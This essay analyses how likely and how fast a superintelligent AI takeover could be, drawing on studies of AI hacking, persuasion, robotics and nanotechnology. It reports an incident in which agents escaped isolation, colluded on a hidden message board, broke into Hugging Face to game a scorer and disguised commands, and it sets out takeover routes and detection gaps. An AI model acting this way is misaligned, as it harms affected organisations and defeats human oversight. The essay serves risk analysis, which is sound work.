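In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence about those skills. It separates two things an attacker needs to do: find a weakness in a program and exploit it, which means using the weakness to make the program do something its owner never allowed.

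To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend among leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These figures measure how early the skill arrived, not how much damage it could do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks for models to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

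The evidence about finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations searching for flaws, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than better searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl is one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

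Most of these tests are easier than a real attack in some respect. In ExploitGym, one of the tests in the index, the testers describe the flaw to the model and switch off the target's standard protections. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. A takeover would probably require defeating some well-defended systems.

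Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. According to the companies, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

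Anthropic had published two smaller results in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The first is an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The second is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use.

These discoveries matter for *s* because they show AI helping to find long-standing weaknesses in systems that people trusted. An AI that found such a weakness and kept it secret would have a kind of advantage that is impossible in chess. Two rich and highly motivated companies need months to replace their cryptography, so defenders could not do it during a takeover attempt that lasted a week. In this case, though, the companies were looking for exactly this ability and found it before release. An AI that wanted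 to keep a discovery secret would have to hide it from the people testing it.

### Persuasion, open and covert

An AI without a body or an army could still get things done by persuading people to do them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI systems with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

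The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number of people | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
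|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but it did not make them significantly more persuasive. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

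Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims also changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI was therefore superhuman in how many claims it could supply, but that falls far short of being able to persuade anyone of anything. It might have no advantage in a conversation where it had to speak at a normal pace.

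The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. This would matter if an AI needed lasting public support, but hardly at all if it needed someone's help for only a few hours.

The researchers in these experiments paid people to hear an argument, whereas Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single,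 openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was detectable but about a tenth as large as the open one.

The chatbot's underlying models were able to persuade people. In a separate test, one direct conversation with either model strongly shifted participants' opinions on basic income. In ordinary use, however, the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. The rest mostly read a remark or two in a conversation about something else. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people the argument reached, the effect was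 less than a fifth as large as in the open conversation, and people who had more of these conversations did not change their minds more.

An AI that tried to secretly win over the public through existing chatbots would need persuasion that is both strong and unnoticed, and in this experiment there was a trade-off between the two. Long, detailed arguments changed minds, but users can recognise them. Passing remarks attracted less attention but had very little effect, and the covert group was still more likely than others to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. Arguing more often or more forcefully would probably have increased both the effect and the suspicion.

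Covert persuasion was also slow to reach people. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument even once. At that pace, an AI with seven days would show one brief remark to about one user in fifteen.

The experiment may also understate how well a superintelligence could influence people. Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be restrained, and they changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. A superintelligence might notice openings that this chatbot missed, or tailor its writing to each reader. It could also lie. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Forged orders and false identities are forms of manipulation, and neither experiment tested them.

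There is little sign so far that AI's apparently superhuman persuasion is changing minds on a large scale outside experiments, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Successful secret influence would be hard to see, so the lack of visible effects proves little by itself. But it is what one would expect if the main obstacle is getting people to talk to the AI at all.

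An AI attempting a takeover might only need to persuade one engineer to approve a change or one official to delay a decision, rather than persuade the public, so the results for direct conversation are more relevant. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a case from the institute's own testing in which a model, without permission, tried to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. But nobody has measured how often an AI could get a trained person to break a serious rule, which is much harder than changing someone's opinion of a policy or getting them to give away a few pence.

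### Acting together without permission

Karnofsky argued that hundreds of millions of AI copies could defeat humanity, assuming that they worked together. In July 2026, a much smaller group of AI copies worked together against their developer's intentions. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of several models, chiefly one it never meant to release. It ran them as separate agents, copies that carry out tasks on their own, and intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

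OpenAI invited researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had joined an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

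The agents organised quickly. The first message on the main board dates from the evening of 8 July, and more than fifty agents had joined within a few hours. They shared out the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments during its active periods. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to learn something useful to the others. By 11 July the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the next day they extended their access across several groups of servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging system. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, where by 19 July they had full administrator control of a research cluster.

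Their aim was much narrower than power over people. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as set and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that scorer. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems because of the same mistaken belief. The incident shows that large numbers of similar copies can all make the same mistake, and that they can do a lot of harm while acting on it.

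The agents were also divided. They got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to stop. Several refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical, and a few took destructive action to prevent the transfer of private data. Many agents plotting together in secret would have to deal with members like these, unless training had made all the copies equally willing to take part.

Nobody stopped the attack on Hugging Face at its height. It subsided after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert detected unusual activity, and the company began shutting down the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI locked away the main model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and delayed its largest training runs. By late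 May, one internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what this meant.

The agents were in an unusually favourable position because OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to see what they could do, and was not running its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring, which it improved with knowledge of this incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring may work less well on the next group of agents if they behave differently. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ordinary customers could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym.

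The independent investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, they found that an agent had disguised one command as another. These were small trials aimed at the scorer, but the same trick would mislead a human reader. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had seen similar escapes, and that METR had documented dozens more cases of AI agents defying their developers' or users' intentions across the major AI companies.

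Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates of computing needs Karnofsky had used, was one of the investigators. In a personal commentary, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation of their own inside an AI company. She considers it plausible that they could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's security, and gain control of its work as people handed more of it over. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems.

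The six months apply only to the first step, though some readers took this as a forecast of takeover within that time. "More than 50% of the way" compares the incident with earlier ones and with an imagined end point, on a scale that nobody has defined. It is not a probability, and the second half of the way could be much harder than the first. Cotra's argument is most persuasive about concealment, because the agents went unstopped for days even though they were hardly trying to hide from people. Most of her route to takeover would still be slow, because it depends on companies and governments choosing to delegate more and more to AI.

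### Controlling robots

Some takeover plans would also require AI systems to do physical work reliably through robots. Suppose one AI-controlled robot succeeds at 61% of its tasks, and another, with a narrower job, succeeds at 96%.

These rates are less impressive when a plan has many steps. If the robot gets only one try at each step, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 61%, it completes ten steps less than 1% of the time. At 96%, it completes ten steps about 66% of the time, but a hundred steps less than 2% of the time.

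If the AI could try each step up to three times, a 61% success rate per step would rise to 1 − 0.39³, or about 94%, and all ten steps would succeed about 54% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some tasks were beyond the model, because retrying would not help with those. A physical plan is therefore far more feasible when the AI has time to retry failed steps and nobody interrupts it, conditions that a sudden takeover would not provide.

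To do without human workers, AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running itself. Even a high success rate on separate tasks would not show that it could. Until it could, it would often have to hire or deceive people to get things done in the physical world.

### What the measurements imply for *s*

Because *s* is already conditional on there being a superintelligence, a current model's lack of skill is little reason to lower *s*. For example, if a robot drops things because the model controlling it is clumsy, a superintelligence would probably control the same robot much better.

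A failure caused by circumstances outside the AI is more informative. Many of the people in the covert persuasion experiment never discussed the economy with their chatbot. A cleverer chatbot could steer them towards the subject, but each attempt would give them another chance to notice the persuasion. The curl result may be a similar case, since even a perfect searcher cannot find flaws that do not exist. But a better searcher might still find flaws in curl, as happened with the cryptographic systems that had also looked sound.

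Successes don't settle the question either, because they show only the least that a more capable system could do in the same situation, and the situation will change. OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its agents since July, and the newer cryptographic standards do not share the weaknesses that the companies found. By the time a superintelligence exists, defences could be stronger because of these warnings, or weaker because companies have given AI systems access to much more.

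Subject to those cautions, the cryptographic findings and the Hugging Face incident should raise *s*, because they make it more likely that a superintelligence would start with secret knowledge of weaknesses, cooperating copies, and developers who are slow to notice. The covert persuasion result should lower *s* somewhat for any plan that depends on secretly winning over the public. The debating results should raise it for plans that require only a few people's help, though by less than one might expect from the word "superhuman". Robots' current reliability should barely change *s*, and matters more for how long a takeover would take.

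Bayes' rule shows how large such changes might be. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In the earlier illustration, *s* averaged 0.16 with a poor starting position and 0.675 with a good one, so even odds gave about 0.42. If an estimator thinks an incident like the one at Hugging Face is twice as probable in a world where a superintelligence would start from a good position, the odds become 2 to 1 and *s* rises to about 0.50. If the covert persuasion result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, the odds fall to 1.6 to 1 and *s* to about 0.48.

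An estimator who believed that companies had already learned most of the lessons of the incident might give it a ratio of 1.2 instead of 2. Before counting the persuasion result, *s* would then rise only from 0.42 to 0.44. Both ratios are defensible, and the choice between them depends more on how developers will treat the agents' successors than on what the agents did in July.

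## Estimating how long the physical steps would take

Even a superintelligence that was certain to win would need some time to take over. Some steps could run at the speed of a computer network, but others would have to wait for people to answer messages or for builders to put up factories. How much of this slow work the AI must finish depends on which event counts as completing the takeover.

### Control, self-sufficiency and extinction

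People use "takeover" for at least three events. The first is effective control, which begins when AI systems decide what happens and people can no longer reverse it. The second is self-sufficiency, when AI systems could survive without any people. The third is extinction, the death of every human.

Cotra introduced the idea of self-sufficiency in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if, were every human to die suddenly, it could keep copying itself indefinitely using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had. It would have to repair its power supply and buildings to stay switched on, and to grow it would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch chips. The test depends on both what AI systems could do and what they are already doing. If people still maintained the power plants when they died, an AI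 capable of the work might not get robots into place before the electricity failed.

An AI has to become self-sufficient before it kills everyone, or it will soon shut down too. But it could take effective control years earlier, without waiting for robots or new chip factories. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world, and keep firm control of it, while people still did key physical work for them. Most rulers in history have likewise depended on the people they ruled.

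Extinction might take the longest of these steps. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in a forecasting tournament on existential risk, who thought the tournament's most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly all humans is "incredibly difficult". But a few survivors on remote islands could hardly reverse a takeover, so the difficulty of killing everyone gives little reason to think people would keep control.

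### Copying software and seizing computers

An AI can copy itself as fast as it can send a file. Suppose its weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries ten gigabits a second. One copy then takes

2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte / 10^10 bits per second = 1,600 seconds

or about 27 minutes. Each copy could send out further copies, so the number could in principle double every half hour. In practice the AI would soon run short of computers able to run it. A large model needs many expensive chips linked together, and most such chips are in data centres whose owners are already using them.

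Software can already do some of this by itself. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' graphics chips to work out how to infect more.

Breaking into a company's systems has so far taken days. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into its servers about three days after the first message on their main board, and gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster about eleven days after that message. A superintelligence would probably be faster, but some delays don't depend on the attacker's speed, such as waiting for an administrator to log in.

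Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could potentially take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen's wording could mean that AI will have the ability by then, or that the takeover would take that long. The remark is easy to mistake for an estimate of this step.

If a government has already put an AI in charge of drones or an electricity grid, the AI doesn't have to seize them and can turn them against people as quickly as its commands take effect. This is the most plausible way for a takeover to happen in seconds, but this estimate excludes the years during which people handed over those systems.

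### Waiting for people and experiments

Persuading one person can be quick. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a single text chat shifted people's opinions, and an AI with a million copies could hold a million such chats at once. But it could not make people read faster, or get a board to meet tomorrow when the rules require two weeks' notice. It would also have to wait for anyone it hired or bribed to do the work.

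AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a reasonable idea of how long it might take to win over a government. Its fictional superintelligence uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, done extremely well, and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials within a few months. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligence could talk any human into anything, but doesn't rule it out. If a superintelligence could do that, winning over a government might take days, because a handful of officials can give binding orders quickly.

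Biological work is slow because living things take time to grow, and researchers often cannot tell whether an experiment has worked until the growing is finished. A superintelligence could choose better experiments, run many in parallel and replace some of them with simulations. But if a project needs five two-week rounds of testing, and each round depends on the results of the one before, the testing takes ten weeks however many copies of the AI work on the project. Skipping tests would save time but make failure more likely, which would lower *s*.

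### How fast robots could multiply

An AI that wanted to do without human hands would need a great many robots. At a steady rate of growth,

time = doubling time × log₂(final number / starting number)

Going from 1 million robots to 1 billion is a thousandfold increase, or almost exactly ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. That takes ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one doubling a month. The doubling time matters far more than the exact number of robots the AI needs, because needing twice as many would add only one doubling.

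Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They doubt this trend is a reliable guide, because production is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a much older product, takes about eight years to double.

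Faster growth would need new factories. According to Denain and Rivière, these take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car factory can be converted in six to ten months. The first parts to run short would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary people manage the work and leave out the effect of robots building robots.

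Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), expects much faster growth. He starts from a cost of about $100,000 per humanoid and an output of perhaps 10,000 a year. If the cost falls by 20% each time output doubles, as it did for solar energy, ten doublings would reduce it to about $10,700 ($100,000 × 0.8^10). Todd's summary of his estimates, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, suggests that converted car factories might make 1 billion robots a year in under five years. From his starting point, output would have to grow at least tenfold a year on average. In the historical cases that Denain and Rivière collected, the fastest growth was less than fivefold a year, for American synthetic rubber during the Second World War.

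In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*, Kokotajlo guessed that the world would be producing a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. If output were 1 million a year when the superintelligence arrived, production would have to double about every five weeks. A new factory takes at least six months to build, so the AI would have to build factories far faster than anyone has so far, or start from a much larger robot industry.

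Once robots can build factories as well as more robots, the whole industrial economy can copy itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated how quickly this could happen from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. If robots did all the work and nearly all output went into further growth, physical output would double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers.

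Binder's one-year figure applies to an economy that is already automated. With today's factories as the starting point, doubling total output would take several years, and doubling electricity generation would take about four. These estimates assume no new technology and no superintelligence, so they are more useful as a cautious forecast than as a limit on how fast a superintelligence could expand production.

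Forethought's *The industrial explosion* (2025) also estimates that robot factories would copy themselves about once a year at first. It suggests that nanotechnology could eventually cut the doubling time to days or weeks. One reader proposed robots made of living tissue, since fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. Flies show that fast copying is physically possible, but they can't make other products as factories do.

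| What doubles | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Today's human economy, according to AI 2027 | About 20 years | About 200 years |
| A fully automated economy, according to Binder | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Humanoid robot production, if the 2022–2025 trend continued | 6 months | 5 years |
| Very small machines, according to Forethought | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |

### Replacing the people who keep the machines running

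Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. They debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed.

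They disagree partly about durability. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. If production is steady, the number of robots in service settles at the production rate multiplied by their average working life. Factories that made a million robots a month would keep 60 million in service if each lasted five years, but only about 230,000 if each lasted a week.

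Cotra replies that robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would make existing machines much more useful. Binder gives some evidence for this, noting that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and that surgeons now operate with such machines. These examples show that machines can do delicate work when controlled well, but technicians maintain the machines, so the examples don't answer Lee's point about repairs.

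Chip factories pose a further problem because much of the knowledge needed to run them is in the heads of their staff. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because it would be profitable, and more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. A superintelligence might learn far faster than a new engineer, but it would still have to make chips to test its settings.

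Lee also expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and keep a person for the rest. These people would be scattered, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Yet he accepts that, if people were willing to wear cameras and earpieces, an AI could direct a whole society of them a decade or more before robots could replace them. Cotra thinks the number of people needed matters most. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could rely on a small group of people it had coerced or who had chosen to help.

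An AI that attacked too early could destroy the industry it ran on. Korhonen, in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, explores this with a model of human industry, machine industry and the computers that both support. If *C* is the amount of working computing power, *S* is the industrial support for it and *r* is how fast computing responds to changes in that support, then

d*C*/d*t* = *r*(*S* − *C*)

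If an attack reduced *S* to zero at once, computing power would shrink in proportion to e^(−*rt*). The model's numbers are illustrative, so it gives no dates. The actual speed of the collapse would depend on what failed first. Chips can last for years, but a data centre that loses mains electricity often has only a few days' fuel for its generators. To outlive humanity, an AI would therefore have to secure its power supply first.

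### Molecular nanotechnology

Most scenarios in which everyone dies in the same second rely on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by positioning molecules precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A tiny "assembler" would press reactive molecules together at chosen points, and each reaction would add a few atoms to a growing structure. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Drexler's later designs used stiff, diamond-like materials, which he called diamondoid.

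In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI uses several generations of tools, each building the next, to make microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread unnoticed and all act at a set time. Synchronizing them would be easy, since they would only need clocks. Growing enough of them would take longer. Growing from a millionth of a gram to a million tonnes takes about 60 doublings (a factor of 10^18), which is two and a half days at one doubling an hour, or two months at one a day. The AI would also need time beforehand to invent the first machine and get somebody to make it.

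Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, but that so many fingers wouldn't fit and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, bring molecules together in the right positions without fingers.

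The two men continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley agreed that controlling a reaction would require "something very much like an enzyme", as quoted in *Grey goo is unlikely*. But he argued that enzymes work in water and so could not build the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that his factories would use neither water nor enzymes, because small conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together. Smalley had shown that nature offers no working model of such a factory, but he had not proved it impossible, and Drexler had no working device. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* called visions of self-copying machines devouring the Earth "probably wide of the mark", but said that "radical nanotechnology" could still bring society great benefits.

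titotal's *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* (2023) examined what laboratories had achieved since. titotal works on computer simulations at this scale, and consulted the physicist Philip Moriarty about the experiments. Researchers had used the tips of special microscopes to move single atoms on surfaces, mostly of silicon, but nobody had built a diamondoid machine part, let alone a machine that copies itself. titotal called the field "fairly dead at the moment", though a reader of the LessWrong copy of *“Diamondoid bacteria” nanobots* knew of at least two private companies working on it.

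The lack of progress on diamondoid machines is only weak evidence that they are impossible, because a neglected field may contain easy discoveries. It is stronger evidence against a superintelligence building them in its first week, because the AI would have few experimental results to learn from and would probably have to do many of the experiments itself.

Yudkowsky treats nanotechnology as a minimum and expects a superintelligence to find better methods that nobody today can name. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks takeover is impossible without diamondoid machines, but it supports a high *s* more than a short lag. Nobody in 1800 could have named the atomic bomb, and building one still took years of industrial work after physicists discovered nuclear fission.

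An unknown method could still be fast. Cotra finds it hard to give a very low probability to superintelligence leading quickly to tiny self-copying machines. An estimator can account for this by reserving some probability for technology nobody has thought of. Suppose known methods give a 1% chance of takeover within a week, and unknown ones add another 2%. Two-thirds of the 3% total then comes from unknown methods, so evidence about robot factories will not change the estimate much.

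### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, a committee votes 6 to 4 in late 2027 to keep using Agent-4, an AI system that shows signs of working against its developer. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and by November 400,000 copies of Agent-5 are running. December 2027 is probably the last month when humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future. Agent-5 might already be able to launch a coup, but people could still switch it off if they tried, so it keeps building their trust.

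During 2028 the United States and China, each advised by its own AI, build special industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of the systems it replaces. By then machines could easily overpower humanity, but Consensus-1 waits until mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its expansion. It then uses biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

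In this story, people lose control a month or two after Agent-5 arrives and die about two and a half years later. The "hours" cover only the killing, which is the last step, and the whole takeover takes much longer. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, still expects an AI system that can match an AI company's researchers in 2027 if current trends continue.

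The robot factories are the most ambitious part of the schedule. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière consider plausible, and the schedule reaches that rate two years sooner. Superintelligent managers, military budgets and robots simpler than humanoids could make up some of the difference. But Agent-5 has existed for only about a year by then, enough time to build one or two generations of factories.

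Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, uses AI 2027 as the main example of what is wrong with extinction scenarios. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects that such scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then two or three vague paragraphs on how everybody dies. Kaveh argues that their writers treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked or a game of chess. In Kaveh's view, moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and an AI could not prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

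The point about hauling applies most strongly to a machine civilisation that appears overnight. In AI 2027, construction takes more than two years, with open support from governments and investors. That may still be too little time, but the factories don't need to be secret. Detection is a more serious problem for the weapons, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also doubts the killing step in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, however, the AI has by 2030 captured the governments and media that might have raised the alarm.

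An AI that attacked in its first week would have no such protection and no factories of its own. Kaveh's objections are therefore strongest against sudden extinction. They hardly apply to the loss of control in December 2027, which involves no worldwide attack and very little hauling.

### The fastest defensible times

The times below are judgements that assume a vastly superhuman AI meeting no organised resistance. Adding them up would overstate the total, because the AI could work on many steps at once. The total depends instead on the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. If people had already connected the AI to important systems, the chain for effective control might include only copying, break-ins and persuasion, and take days or weeks. The chain for self-sufficiency also includes building factories and power plants, and would take years unless the AI invented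 a much faster way to build.

| Step | Fastest defensible time | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Using systems that people have already put under the AI's control | Seconds to hours | How quickly commands take effect |
| Copying the AI to computers it can already use | Minutes to hours | Connection speed and the supply of suitable chips |
| Breaking into well-guarded networks | Hours to days | Finding weaknesses, and waiting for people to log in or make mistakes |
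| Getting one person's help | Minutes to days | How fast people read and act, and whether they agree |
| Winning over a government or large company | Weeks to months | Meetings, approvals and the time it takes to earn trust |
| Biological work that needs new experiments | Weeks to months | Growth, and rounds of testing that must follow one another |
| Opening new robot factories | 6 to 10 months | Construction, equipment and scarce parts |
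| Going from 1 million robots to 1 billion | About 1 year with monthly doubling, 10 years with yearly doubling | How fast factories can copy themselves |
| Replacing the people who run power plants and chip factories | Several years | Reliable robots, repairs and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Making self-copying nanotechnology | Unknown for the first machine, then days to months to multiply | Experiments that nobody has done |

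## Allowing for resistance by humans and rival AIs

All of those times assume that nobody fights back. Opposition lowers *s*, because people or rival AI systems may stop an attempt that would otherwise have worked. It could also lengthen the takeover lag, if the AI spends months preparing for resistance, or shorten it, if the AI strikes early for fear of discovery.

### Christiano's scenario

In his November 2026 interview with Patel, Christiano described a route to takeover, which the mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A group of AI agents inside a company goes rogue, as happened at OpenAI in July, but these agents are far more capable. They gain effective control of the company and copy themselves out of it. Billions of superhuman copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally they overthrow the US government.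 Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, though he stresses how uncertain that is. The six to twelve months include the time needed to build the system, so they are not an estimate of the takeover lag.

While the agents are still inside the company, staff might notice them doing work that nobody assigned, or see data leaving the network. Staff could stop the agents within minutes if they still controlled the computers, but noticing the problem would probably take longer. In July, OpenAI's security alert came eleven days after the agents began to organise. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He also warned in Toronto that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).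 A reassuring test result is therefore weak evidence that the company is still in control.

This stage of Christiano's scenario seems to require AI to escape fully and to infiltrate a company from inside. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that both remain hypothetical, although AI agents have already broken out of their restrictions and into other organisations' systems.

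Once copies of the AI spread to other companies' computers, many more people could notice. A data centre's owner might find chips doing work that no customer ordered, and could disconnect them within hours. Disconnecting every copy would take far longer, because thousands of owners would have to act and hospitals, banks and power companies use many of the same machines. Ordinary cyberattacks already cost trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut considers them largely manageable because defenders find and repair weaknesses about as soon as attackers find them. An attacker with billions of skilled copies could find weaknesses faster than defenders could repair them, at least until defenders had AI of similar quality.

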